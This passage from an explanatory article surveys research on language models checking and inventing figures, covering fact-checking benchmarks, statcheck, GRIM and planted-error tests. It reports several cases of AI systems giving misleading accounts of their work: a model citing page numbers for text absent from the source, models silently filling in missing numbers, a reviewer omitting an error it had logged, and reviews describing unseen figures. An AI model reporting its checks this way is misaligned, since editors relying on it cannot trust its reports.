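| Original model | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5% | 96.7% |
| Also trained on questions and calculations | 90.8% | 90.0% |

The fine-tuned models had memorised figures from their training and inserted them into unrelated summaries. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries from the third version. In one example, the source gave growth of 142%, but the models wrote 11–14%.

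Better arithmetic did not prevent this. A version trained only on calculations got 32% of a set of financial problems right to within 1%, compared with none for the original model. Yet adding calculations to the training for summaries made the inventions more frequent. To check whether the larger amount of training was responsible, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its rate of inventions was lower, at 64.6%, partly because some of its summaries repeated one sentence until they reached the length limit.

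A commercial assistant is unlikely to invent figures nearly this often. The result matters more to organisations that fine-tune a small model on their own old reports, because the model may learn last year's figures along with the house style.

### Searching the source for a figure

A computer search can expose an invented figure without understanding the text. The program converts every figure to one notation, so that £48.6m and £48,600,000 match, and then looks for each figure in the source. If it skips the conversion, it will flag real figures as invented. Most of the figures that Li and Liu's original model seemed to have invented were real amounts from company filings that their detection program had failed to match.

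The search also catches altered figures that look reasonable. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* describes a model that gave a company's revenue as $2,949m when the filing had $2,977m. The difference is less than 1%, so the answer would pass a test with a 5% margin. But the characters "2,94" do not occur in the relevant part of the filing, so a search finds the error. The model needed that revenue as the starting point for a five-year forecast, so the error could affect every later year.

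Searching the source for a derived figure gives the same result whether the figure is right or wrong. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a test of financial calculations, includes a company figure that fell from $25.64bn to $23.22bn, a change of −9.44%. Mistral-7B gave +6.83%. If the filing prints neither percentage, a search finds neither. A person checking the answer has to identify the two numbers, choose the formula and redo the division, which takes longer than a search and leaves room for the same mistakes the model can make. The newer Ministral 3 8B got 72% of the calculations right, compared with Mistral-7B's 29%, but whenever it got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign.

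Finding a figure in the source document is stronger evidence that it is correct when the figure is long. There are 900 three-digit whole numbers, so if a document contains 90 of them, a wrong three-digit number picked at random has a 10% chance of being in the document. If the document contained 90 six-digit numbers instead, the chance for a wrong six-digit number would be 1 in 10,000. Real errors are not random, however, and a search can't catch a figure copied from the wrong row, because that figure is also in the document.

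### A real number with the wrong label

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested how much a search misses. Ten small open models answered questions about recent filings by 45 large US companies. Each answer had to include a page number and a quotation from that page. A program then checked whether the quotation appeared word for word on that page and contained the number in the answer.

The ten models answered between 17.1% and 82.7% of the answerable questions correctly with valid evidence. Together, they gave 944 wrong answers that passed every check. In 57% of these, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong, such as thousands instead of millions. Another 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column, and the remaining 13% were the wrong item.

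One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to 30 September 2025. The line in the filing reads "Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145", with negative numbers in brackets. The correct answer was 3,145, in millions of dollars. Qwen3.5-9B answered −2,874 and quoted the line exactly. The line does not show which column is which, because the headings are further up the page.

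The council's document could cause the same trouble. A search for the figure would miss the error in a sentence that gives the largest department £18.9m this year, because £18.9m appears in the document as last year's figure. Nandula suggests requiring the model to quote the column heading and the statement of units as well, so that a program can check how they relate to the figure. An editor can make the same check by eye.

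In Nandula's test, sending failed answers back to the model for a second attempt raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the checks. For Microsoft's Phi-4, 16 of 177 second attempts produced wrong answers that passed. A model can pass the checks by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong number.

The illustrative 99.9% is reasonable for reproducing digits, but these results also show that it is too high for finding the right figure in a complicated document. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude extracted 1,873 items from ten clinical trials and got 94.8% right overall, but only 78% of the patients' baseline characteristics. The main errors were in the numbers of participants.

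An extracted figure remains more reliable even when the model reads less accurately, because deriving a figure also requires reading its operands. If the model reads each operand correctly 94.8% of the time and the other rates stay the same, a figure derived from two operands is right only 87% of the time. A derived figure can be more reliable when its operands are much easier to find than the printed result. For example, a model might correctly add four allocations from a clear table but miss a total that appears only in a footnote.

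### When the source is wrong

A faithful copy repeats any error in the source. The abstract of Li and Liu's paper puts the highest rate of invented amounts at 98%, while their results table has 90.8%. A summary with either figure would pass a check that only searches the paper for it. Nguyen and colleagues say their benchmark has 1,624 questions, but the four groups they list contain 240, 600, 383 and 201, which add up to 1,424. Adding up the groups reveals the discrepancy, but searching for the larger number doesn't, because it appears in both the abstract and the table.

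Reference answers prepared by experts can be wrong too. Courvoisier and colleagues had two people extract the number of patients in each trial and a third settle disagreements. When at least four models agreed on a different answer, another reviewer rechecked the human answer and corrected it in 18 of 45 cases. According to *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), audits of a widely used set of medical calculations found that many of the original answers were wrong, ambiguous or impossible to compute.

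A printed percentage is a figure that somebody else derived. If the council's press release gives growth of 7.1% because a press officer divided by the wrong year's total, a model can extract that figure correctly and the story will still be wrong. Extraction only removes the risk that the model will miscalculate.

Recalculating a figure can reveal an error that a search cannot. If the council prints a total of £53.2m and the four departments add up to £52.3m, something is wrong, but the sum doesn't show whether the mistake is in the total or in one of the departments. The editor has to ask the council, and should not let the model change either figure in the meantime.

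## Checking a numerical claim against evidence

Recalculating shows whether the figures in a document agree with each other. Checking a claim against evidence takes more work, because the two usually come from different people, who may not have measured the same thing. To check a councillor's claim that "spending rose 8%", a model has to establish what the councillor meant, find the right evidence, and then decide how closely the figures must match.

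### From the claim to a verdict

The councillor didn't mention a period or explain what "spending" covers. The whole budget rose 7.6% and the largest department's budget rose 13.2%, so a model that checks the claim against the department's figure will reject a fair statement. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) describes how human fact-checkers find evidence for each numerical aspect of a claim before they judge it.

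Some systems imitate this by splitting a claim into smaller ones, but splitting can make them perform worse. Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, used a small Llama model to split each claim into at most two parts, and their checker got worse on most measures. One possible reason is that, during training, each part was given the whole claim's verdict. If "spending rose 8% to £60m" is false because of the £60m, the checker also learns that "spending rose 8%" is false.

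Next, the model needs evidence. Search programs often rank documents by the words they share with the claim, and *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as frequently noisy, only partly relevant or even contradictory. A document may also contain the right number only because it quotes the claim. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) gives the example of a US senator's claim that 36,000 people a year would die if Congress repealed a health law. The correct verdict is false, but the article used as evidence contains the figure because it quotes the senator's tweet. For the councillor's claim, the reporter needs the budget paper, not another report of the same remark.

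The claim and the evidence then have to use the same definitions. A budget is a plan, and actual spending may differ. The councillor may also have allowed for inflation. If prices rose 3%, a 7.6% rise in cash is a 4.5% rise in real terms.

If the evidence doesn't give the percentage, the model has to calculate it. In another example from *NumPert*, a claim says a city's pension fund has a quarter of a billion dollars but needs $1.2bn, which would make it 21% funded. The evidence puts it at 31.4%, or about $377m, yet the claim is labelled "true". The paper prints only part of the evidence, and the rest may explain the difference, but a checker that did the division would have good reason to hesitate before calling the claim true.

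Finally, the model gives a verdict. In the competition that Anik and colleagues entered, "true" means that the evidence fully supports the claim, and "false" means that it clearly refutes it. "Conflicting" covers evidence that is ambiguous, contradictory or only partly supportive. An editor would want to separate disagreement between sources from partial support, because the first needs a phone call to resolve and the second means rewriting the claim. An editor also needs a fourth answer, "no evidence found", which should never count as "true".

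### How much rounding to allow

At 7.6%, the councillor's 8% is correct to the nearest whole percent. Small changes in the wording would change the verdict.

| Claim | What it allows | Verdict at 7.6% |
|---|---|---|
| rose 8% | 7.5% to 8.5% | true |
| rose 8.0% | 7.95% to 8.05% | false |
| rose nearly 8% | slightly under 8% | true |
| rose between 7% and 8% | anything in that range | true |
| rose more than 8% | only figures above 8% | false |

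"About" has no agreed margin of error. A reasonable rule is to round the evidence to the same precision as the claim and see whether the two match. If a budget is £52.3m, "about £50m" is acceptable because £52.3m rounds to £50m to the nearest ten million. "About £55m" isn't, because £52.3m rounds to £50m to the nearest five million.

Researchers who test checkers also have to set tolerances, and theirs are looser. When Aarnes and Setty replace a number with a range that should keep the claim true, they generally extend it 10% either side, which for £52.3m is roughly £47m to £58m. To make an "about" figure false, they multiply the number by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 before rounding it. A false version of £52.3m would therefore be at least £20m out, so a checker could pass that test and still accept "about £55m". They also round dates to the nearest decade, so "about 2020" counts as true for 2017,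 though an editor would reject it.

### QuanTemp and the CheckThat! competitions

Much of this research uses *QuanTemp*, a collection of real numerical claims that fact-checking organisations had already judged. V and Anand (2024) built it because earlier work had relied mainly on artificial claims. Its more than 15,000 claims come from 45 organisations and involve comparisons, statistics, intervals and dates. The collection also includes over 423,000 snippets of evidence.

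In 2025, the annual fact-checking competition CheckThat! used this data for a task and added claims in Spanish and Arabic. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) defines a numerical claim as one that requires validating an explicit or implicit quantity or time. "Spending doubled" would therefore qualify, even though it contains no digits.

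The usual score is macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of the checker's uses of that label that are right, and recall is the share of claims with that label that it finds. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels. It matters because the labels are unbalanced. Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, and one QuanTemp test set, with the conflicting claims removed, has 264 true claims and 615 false ones. A program that always answered "false" would be right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 41 out of 100.

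V and Anand's best baseline system scored 58.3 in 2024. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 59.5 in English, 50.3 in Spanish and 96.0 in Arabic.

Scores can also drop sharply on new claims. Anik and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and reported a macro-F1 of 94.5 on claims they had set aside from the training data. That figure can't be right, because macro-F1 is the average of the scores for the three labels, and those were 93.0, 89.9 and 82.3, which average 88.4. On the competition's test set the model scored 42.4, far below either figure.

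The 2026 competition changed the task. According to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026), each training claim comes with 20 pieces of reasoning written by GPT-4o mini, each ending in a verdict. Competitors build a program that ranks these pieces by how well they lead to the correct verdict, then gives a final answer.

Sinha and Shrestha entered this competition. Their main checker, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 88.77 on false claims and 72.42 on true ones, but only 12.74 on conflicting ones. They report a macro-F1 of 58.98, but these three scores average 57.98, so one of the four figures must be wrong. If the macro-F1 should be 57.98, the main checker did slightly worse than their much simpler second program, which compares words, numbers and dates and scored 58.78. In Arabic, their best checker scored 84.85, helped by a test set with no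 conflicting claims.

English scores have stayed just below 60 for three years. Checkers may still have improved, since the test sets changed and many of the systems were small. The scores do show that much of the difficulty comes from the conflicting label.

### Whether numerical claims are harder to check

Struß and colleagues state that numerical claims are harder for language models to verify than other claims. Low scores on QuanTemp can't establish this, because QuanTemp contains only numerical claims and so has no scores on other claims to compare them with.

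*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims of all kinds in 30 languages. Its detailed analysis of errors by one model, GPT-3.5, compared claims with and without numerical data. The presence of numerical data on its own did not significantly affect the error rate. The way a claim was expressed mattered far more, as GPT-3.5 made errors on 41.2% of claims stated as facts and 21.3% of those expressed as opinions.

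However, the models had no evidence to consult, so they had to rely on memory and on how plausible a claim sounded. A claim can sound plausible with or without a number. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and the study relied on it to identify which claims contained numerical data. The study is a good reason to doubt that numbers always make a claim harder to check, but it can't show how well a model compares a number with a document. To measure that, researchers have to change only the number.

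### Six ways to alter a number

*NumPert* tests models on claims from QuanTemp with altered numbers. Aarnes and Setty started with 260 true claims, 604 false ones and the evidence for each, and removed the fact-checkers' summaries so that models couldn't read the verdict there. They then changed the numbers in six ways and checked the altered claims by hand.

The evaluation covered eight main models, three of them both with and without reasoning. The table shows how often three of the models answered correctly with the basic "zero-shot" prompt, which contains instructions but no examples. In the first row the right answer is "true", and in the others the change has made it "false".

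| Change to a true claim | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76% | 83% | 87% |
| Random number | 100,000 → 423,823 | 89% | 97% | 91% |
| Wrong approximation | 1,025 → about 1,200 | 94% | 95% | 88% |
| Wrong range | 25% → between 30% and 40% | 92% | 93% | 82% |
| Wrong number in words | 12 → fifteen | 86% | 84% | 69% |
| Minus sign added | 4% → −4% | 33% | 55% | 63% |
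| Number masked | 100,000 → ###### | 20% | 26% | 11% |

No model scored above 26% zero-shot on masked numbers. The models did much better when the claim contained an ordinary wrong number, although Llama missed almost a third of the wrong numbers written out in words.

Changing a number also lowered accuracy when the claim stayed true. Gemini without reasoning accepted 83% of the unaltered true claims, but only 61% when a number was rounded and 44% when it was replaced with a range containing the right number.

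Adding one true and one false example to the prompt often lowered scores. Llama's score on wrong ranges, for instance, fell from 82% to 58%. Aarnes and Setty also tested Qwen3 and Gemini with a prompt that included an example of each kind of change. Qwen3 without reasoning rose from 16% to 68% on masked numbers, and Gemini with reasoning rose from 59% to 88% on minus signs. But Gemini with reasoning also accepted fewer of the unaltered true claims, 63% instead of 72%. The answer to every added example was "false", so part of the improvement probably came from the models answering "false" more often, whatever the claim.

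### Why a checker accepts an altered claim

Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning of Qwen3 and Gemini on claims that the models had wrongly accepted. When a number was masked with # signs, the models often treated the signs as a blank to fill in. One claim was that a state government had spent "more than" a masked sum on vehicles. Gemini found $11 million in the evidence, filled it in and judged the claim true. When a number was negative, the models often ignored the minus sign as a stray hyphen.

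The models also accepted small differences between a claim and its evidence. In one case, the claim said $330,000 and the evidence said $300,000, and Gemini accepted the claim as essentially true. After it was given the examples of altered claims, it rejected the claim because of the same 10% gap.

Qwen3 sometimes found a discrepancy and then dismissed it. One claim mentioned about 34,000 veterans, but the highest figure in the evidence was 23,000. Qwen3 repeated the 23,000 figure 198 times in nearly 7,000 tokens of reasoning and still got the verdict wrong. With the examples in the prompt, it reached the right verdict in about 200 tokens. On average, Qwen3's reasoning was more than twice as long when it was wrong. That doesn't prove that long reasoning causes errors, because harder claims probably also take more reasoning.

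All of these mistakes are easier to make when the rest of the sentence matches the evidence. An altered claim still has the right subject, place and year, so a model that relies mainly on the wording will accept it. The original claims and verdicts were public, so a model may also have been trained on them and be repeating the verdict on the unaltered version.

### Training on altered claims

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that checkers rely on wording. Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on QuanTemp claims, with and without altered numbers, and compared them with GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the share of correct answers, and all its Qwen3 models have 8 billion parameters.

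| Model | True claims, unaltered | Altered and now false | Altered but still true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78% | 74% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| Qwen3, not fine-tuned | 86% | 63% | 85% |
| Qwen3, trained on unaltered claims | 96% | 9% | 96% |
| Qwen3, trained on both | 93% | 98% | 91% |
| Qwen3, trained on altered claims only | 95% | 99% | 94% |

A model trained on unaltered claims appeared to do very well on them, but when a changed number made a claim false, the model still accepted it 91% of the time. It had learned to confirm claims whose wording fitted the evidence, and its training had never penalized ignoring the figures.

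Adding altered claims to the training fixed this. The 8-billion-parameter model caught 97.7% of the changes that should reverse the verdict, compared with 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 73.9% for Gemini. Even a 0.6-billion-parameter model caught 88%. The share caught in Spanish claims also rose, from 74% to 97%, without any training in Spanish. The 74% is unreliable, though, because it excludes the three-quarters of Spanish claims on which the untrained model gave no usable verdict.

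The training has to include the kinds of change the model is meant to catch. A model trained on every kind except masking caught only 13% of masked numbers.

In the last column, which covers changes that should not alter the verdict, the model trained on both kinds of claim scored 91%, about 4 points below the one trained only on unaltered claims but above the untrained model's 85%. These results are for compressed versions of Qwen3. In the uncompressed versions, the untrained model scored 97% and the trained one 91%, but the untrained model gave no usable verdict on 40% of these claims. Training on both kinds of claim therefore probably lowers accuracy on such changes by a few points, and training on altered claims alone avoided most of that loss.

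Aarnes and Setty found a more serious weakness when they changed the evidence instead of the claim. They used VitaminC, a dataset that pairs a claim with a Wikipedia sentence before and after an edit, so that one version supports the claim and the other refutes it. The untrained Qwen3 model judged both versions correctly in 84% of pairs, compared with 54% for the model trained on altered claims. The trained model accepted "$24.9 million" as evidence that a film had grossed "more than $25 million", because it had learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal. A prompt that explained the mistake recovered only about half of the lost accuracy.

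Training on both datasets raised the score to 97% and kept the model accurate on QuanTemp. Still, a specialised checker can be nearly perfect on the errors in its training data but worse than an ordinary model on a common type of claim, such as "more than 8%".

### How closely the tests resemble an editor's errors

Masked numbers are rare in finished text. A spreadsheet may show # signs when a column is too narrow, and a writer may leave a placeholder in a draft, but a simple search finds both. The label is also debatable, because a claim with its number missing is incomplete rather than false, and the tests gave models no way to answer "can't tell". The low scores show that a model may fill in a missing number from the evidence without saying so, but they are a poor estimate of how often it would miss a wrong figure.

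Wrong signs are more realistic, since models do sometimes drop a minus sign when they calculate a change. In prose, though, a writer is more likely to put "rose" for "fell" than to write "rose −4%". GPT-5.4 Pro caught 39% of the altered claims of this type, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

These two categories lower the overall scores. Without them, GPT-5.4 Pro's score rises from 74% to about 90%, and the trained Qwen3 model scores about 97%, so the advantage of training shrinks from 24 points to 7. The 90% is the better guide to how a strong general model handles an ordinary wrong number when given the right evidence.

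Even that may be too optimistic for typical slips. Aarnes and Setty also grouped their altered claims, including those that were false to begin with, by how much the number had changed. The untrained Qwen3 model judged 88% of claims correctly when the change was 10% or less, and 97% when it was more than 100%. Swapping two digits to turn £48.6m into £46.8m changes the amount by less than 4%, so it falls in the hardest group.

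The tests leave out several other parts of an editor's work. The altered claims don't cover unit conversions, date arithmetic or figures in tables, and none of the tests involves a contradiction between two passages of the same manuscript. None of the alterations turned a false claim into a true one. The models were also given suitable evidence, so the scores don't reflect how often they would fail to find it themselves.

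These datasets also contain mostly false claims, whereas most figures in a competent draft are right, so an editor will notice wrong rejections more. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 22% of the true claims that nobody had altered. At that rate, it would mark 11 of the 50 correct figures in a story as false. Some of its rejections may be fair, since removing the fact-checkers' summaries could have removed the proof as well, and a reporter who has the budget paper should see fewer.

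## Finding numerical errors in a manuscript

An editor often has only the manuscript, with no outside evidence to check it against. The editor can still find many numerical errors by checking whether the figures are consistent with one another. For example, if 18 of 24 people agreed with a statement, the share who agreed must be 75%, not 72%.

### Checks that need no outside source

Suppose the council publishes a report on a survey of residents alongside its budget, and the draft contains five slips.

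| Check | In the draft | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Total against parts | 31 homeowners and 24 tenants, "56 residents in all" | 31 + 24 = 55 |
| Percentage against count | "18 of the 24 tenants (72%)" | 18 ÷ 24 = 75% |
| Abstract against table | spending up 7.9% in the abstract, 7.6% in the table | the same rise has two values |
| Text against figure | "satisfaction has fallen every year" | the line on the chart rises in the last year |
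| p-value against test statistic | t(53) = 1.80, p = .04 | the p-value should be .08 |

A reader needs only a calculator to add up the residents and redo the percentage. Noticing the two values for the rise in spending requires recognising that sentences several pages apart describe the same quantity, and checking the claim about satisfaction requires looking at the chart.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real difference between the groups. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. Anyone can recalculate the p-value from the test statistic (here t = 1.80) and the degrees of freedom (here 55 residents minus 2 groups, or 53). The slip in the council's draft matters because it makes a nonsignificant result (p = .08) look significant (p = .04).

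### statcheck

The free program statcheck checks p-values automatically. Its developers explain in LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018) that it converts an article to plain text, searches for statistical results, recomputes each p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, and flags any that don't match. This works in psychology because the field's strict reporting style means that results always appear in the same form, such as "t(53) = 1.80, p = .04". The program would miss many results in a field with less consistent reporting.

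*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985-2013)* reports the results of running statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight major journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests were published with at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic. One in eight had a gross inconsistency that may have affected the conclusion.

Statcheck sometimes flags correct results. Its website lists several causes, including one-tailed tests, p-values that the authors corrected for running several tests, and text garbled in the conversion from PDF. A one-tailed test looks for a difference in one direction only, which halves the p-value. If the council's researchers ran one, their .04 is right and the draft only needs a note that the test was one-tailed.

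### The GRIM test

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced an even simpler check, for averages of whole numbers. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Whole-number ratings must add up to a whole number, so only certain averages are possible for a given number of ratings.

Their invented example is a study in which 28 students rate from 1 to 7 how far they believe that pigs can fly. The reported mean is 5.19. Multiplying it by the number of students gives

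5.19 × 28 = 145.32

The real total must be a whole number, and the nearest candidates are 145 and 146:

145 ÷ 28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18

146 ÷ 28 = 5.214, which rounds to 5.21

An invented study reports a mean rating of 5.19 from 28 students, but no set of 28 whole-number ratings has that mean, so the mean or the number of students is wrong. The study also reports t(53) = 3.56, p < .001, which statcheck would pass because that t does give a p-value below .001. The t also follows from the printed means and standard deviations, so checking that these figures agree with each other would not reveal the error.

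The method also works for percentages. Brown and Heathers leave it to readers to show that no whole number of people out of 847 rounds to 29.1%. The nearest counts, 246 and 247, give 29.0% and 29.2%.

GRIM loses power as the group grows. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a random error in the mean has about a 72% chance of failing the test. With 75 people the chance is 25%, and with 100 or more people, practically every mean reported to two decimal places passes.

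Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent psychology articles. Only 71 contained suitable data, and 36 of those had at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error.

### When a correct mean fails GRIM

GRIM's arithmetic is certain, but its assumptions may not hold. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute in which critics applied GRIM to attractiveness scores from some studies of smell. The studies' authors replied that each score averaged two or three ratings, so the right divisor was two or three times the number of participants. With that divisor, some of the "impossible" means became possible. Ages cause similar trouble because some researchers record them in whole years and others calculate them from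 dates of birth.

A missing zero can also change the result. For 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if the author rounded to one decimal place, because a total of 54 or 55 would give it. But if the author wrote 3.40 and a typesetter dropped the zero, the mean is impossible, because no whole-number total lies between 54.32 and 54.48.

Experts disagree even about how to round exact halves. The 2026 commentary counts means of 5.67 and 5.77 among 40 cancer patients as borderline failures. The nearest possible totals give means of exactly 5.675 and 5.775. Brown and Heathers accept a final 5 rounded either up or down, so both means would pass under their rule. An editor who finds a GRIM failure should ask the author how the scores were recorded and how many people answered, and should not treat the failure as evidence of fabrication.

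### A model and a program on the same manuscript

Programs like statcheck do their arithmetic exactly and give the same answer every time, but they find only the kinds of error their programmers anticipated. A language model can identify "tenants' satisfaction" on page 2 and "the mean for renters" on page 9 as the same quantity, but it may also miss a contradiction or report one that isn't there.

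*Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (Ozaki, 2026) compared a 220-line program that uses no language model with 17 language models that can run on an office computer. The test manuscript broke a journal's rules in 40 places. Many of these rules involve counting or comparing, such as a 100-word limit that one caption exceeded by 34 words. The program found 31 of the violations in under a tenth of a second. The best model found 36 in 12 minutes, and together they found all 40. On a corrected version of the manuscript, the program raised no false alarms and the model raised one.

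The program found four violations that the best model missed. None of the 62 model runs caught one of these, a set of tables numbered out of order. But the program's score is probably too high, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both planted the violations and wrote the program. A manuscript from someone else would contain mistakes that Claude Code had not foreseen.

Some errors are hard for both models and programs to find. In another manuscript, a simulation lasting 200 nanoseconds supposedly showed the saturation of a process with a period of 2.5 milliseconds. Only one of the 17 models noticed the mismatch, and a program would need a rule for that particular comparison. Ozaki's paper contains an error of the same sort as those in the benchmark. It puts the gap at "nearly five" orders of magnitude, but the period is 12,500 times as long as the simulation, which is just over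 four.

### Errors that researchers planted

Measuring recall requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers usually plant them. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 alter machine-learning papers so that one of the main claims no longer held. This produced 713 paper-error pairs. Five models then read the PDFs and listed up to ten suspect passages, most serious first. A model succeeded if any of its passages matched the altered text.

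| Model | 1 guess | 3 guesses | 6 guesses | 10 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% |

These rates understate how often models catch ordinary slips. Xi and colleagues asked for deep conceptual flaws rather than wrong digits. They also discarded an error if the model that wrote it judged it too easy or could find it again, which removed 61% of Gemini's errors and 93% of GPT-5's. All five models are also at least a year old. The difference between the rates for one guess and for ten is more useful to an editor. GPT-5 usually listed about nine passages, and the planted error was rarely at the top, so anyone using such a list has to read all of it.

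Models seem to find fewer errors when their task is broader. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems that write full peer reviews, using 115 papers with one planted error each. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. Overlooked numerical inconsistencies were among the main causes of failure. Sometimes the system noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and checked that each was detectable. Two models with downloadable weights, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reviewed the papers with and without the figures. The table shows how often they found three types of error when the prompt simply asked for a review.

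| Planted error | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid p-value or statistical claim | 67% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
| Changed number in the abstract or introduction | 36% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The examples suggest that the p-values were easier because the contradiction can sit within a single sentence, while noticing a changed number can require comparing two distant passages. In one example, Alharbi added "(p = 0.08)" after "significantly outperforms the baseline". A model has an advantage over statcheck here because the sentence has no test statistic to recalculate from. In an example of a changed number, the abstract gives a speed-up of 2.5 times, but the results still give 2.25.

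The models Alharbi tested found 12.1% of errors across all types. A one-sentence instruction to check the abstract against the results and tables, and the text against the figures, raised this to 22.2%. Detection was lower when the models received the figures, and neither model reliably caught errors that only the image could reveal. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had never received. Stronger commercial models, which Alharbi didn't test, would probably do better on all of this.

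The most worrying result comes from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the model checked a table of data extracted from ten documents. The researchers planted errors in the table and told Claude to compare it carefully with the documents, but it caught only 2 of 39. It approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. After the researchers swapped whole columns and rows, it approved 40 misplaced cells and cited page numbers in support. It also cited pages for two sentences inserted at random, though neither was in the document.

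Stewart-Evans and colleagues ran this test in autumn 2024 and gave the model five documents at a time with a long set of instructions, so the 5% recall is weak evidence about current models. The page numbers are still a useful warning, because a model can write a page number as easily as any other figure, without having checked the source. An editor should open the cited page before relying on it.

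### Errors already in published papers

Planted errors may differ from the ones people make. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for real errors in 2,500 published machine-learning papers. GPT-5 read each paper and listed objective mistakes, such as miscalculations, wrong formulas and text that contradicted a table. A second run of GPT-5 then checked each item and removed those it judged false alarms.

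To measure precision, the researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Most of the confirmed errors were minor, but the researchers judged that 86 could affect the results or mislead a reader. They had chosen papers with at least one flag that GPT-5 classified as serious, so precision could differ in papers without one.

To measure recall, researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that members of their team had co-written. The checker found 60.0% of them. It did best on formulas (66.7%) and tables and figures (61.9%), and worst on running text (55.9%) and cross-references (53.8%). Its overall recall was much higher than the 39.1% reported for the same model in *FLAWS*. The most likely reason is that the planted mistakes included simple miscalculations and typing errors, and nobody had filtered out the easy ones.

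The checker flagged an average of 4.66 possible mistakes per paper. If 83% of these were real, and those real ones made up 60% of all the mistakes, a typical paper had roughly 6.5 mistakes and the checker missed about 2.6 of them.

People and models also find different errors. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) had four models answer a long questionnaire about each of 24 cancer papers, which asked, among other things, whether the paper contradicted itself. A human evaluator had found 13 contradictions. GPT-5 found only one of those, but it also found five real ones that the evaluator had missed and reported two that weren't real. With so little overlap, both lists were probably far from complete.

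The researchers then gave the models only the passages that contained the 13 contradictions. GPT-5 found 12 of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. The researchers blame the earlier failures on the limits of the context window, which is doubtful because each model could take in at least 128,000 tokens, enough for a whole paper and the questionnaire. The short extracts also narrowed the search and removed most of the reading. Either way, an editor will probably find more errors by giving a model a table and the paragraph that describes it than by uploading the entire manuscript.

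In one of the false alarms, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the figures for some subgroups didn't add up to the total, although the sum in its own answer showed that they did. An editor can dismiss a flag like that in seconds by reading the model's working.

### How many of the flags are real

Suppose a manuscript has 200 figures and 4 of them are wrong. A checker has 70% recall and raises a false alarm on 3% of the correct figures. On average it will produce

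4 × 0.70 = 2.8 real flags

196 × 0.03 = 5.9 false flags

The editor gets about nine flags, of which about three are real errors, a precision of 32%. About one error stays in the text. Most of the flags are false even with a 3% false alarm rate, because there are 49 times as many correct figures as wrong ones.

If the editor accepted every flag as a correction, they would fix about three errors and introduce about six, leaving seven wrong figures in the manuscript instead of four.

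The table shows how the result changes with the checker and the draft.

| Wrong figures out of 200 | Recall | False alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Precision | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 3% | 2.8 | 5.9 | 32% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 90% | 3% | 3.6 | 5.9 | 38% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 70% | 1% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 59% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 70% | 3% | 0.7 | 6.0 | 10% | 0.3 |
| 20 | 70% | 3% | 14.0 | 5.4 | 72% | 6.0 |

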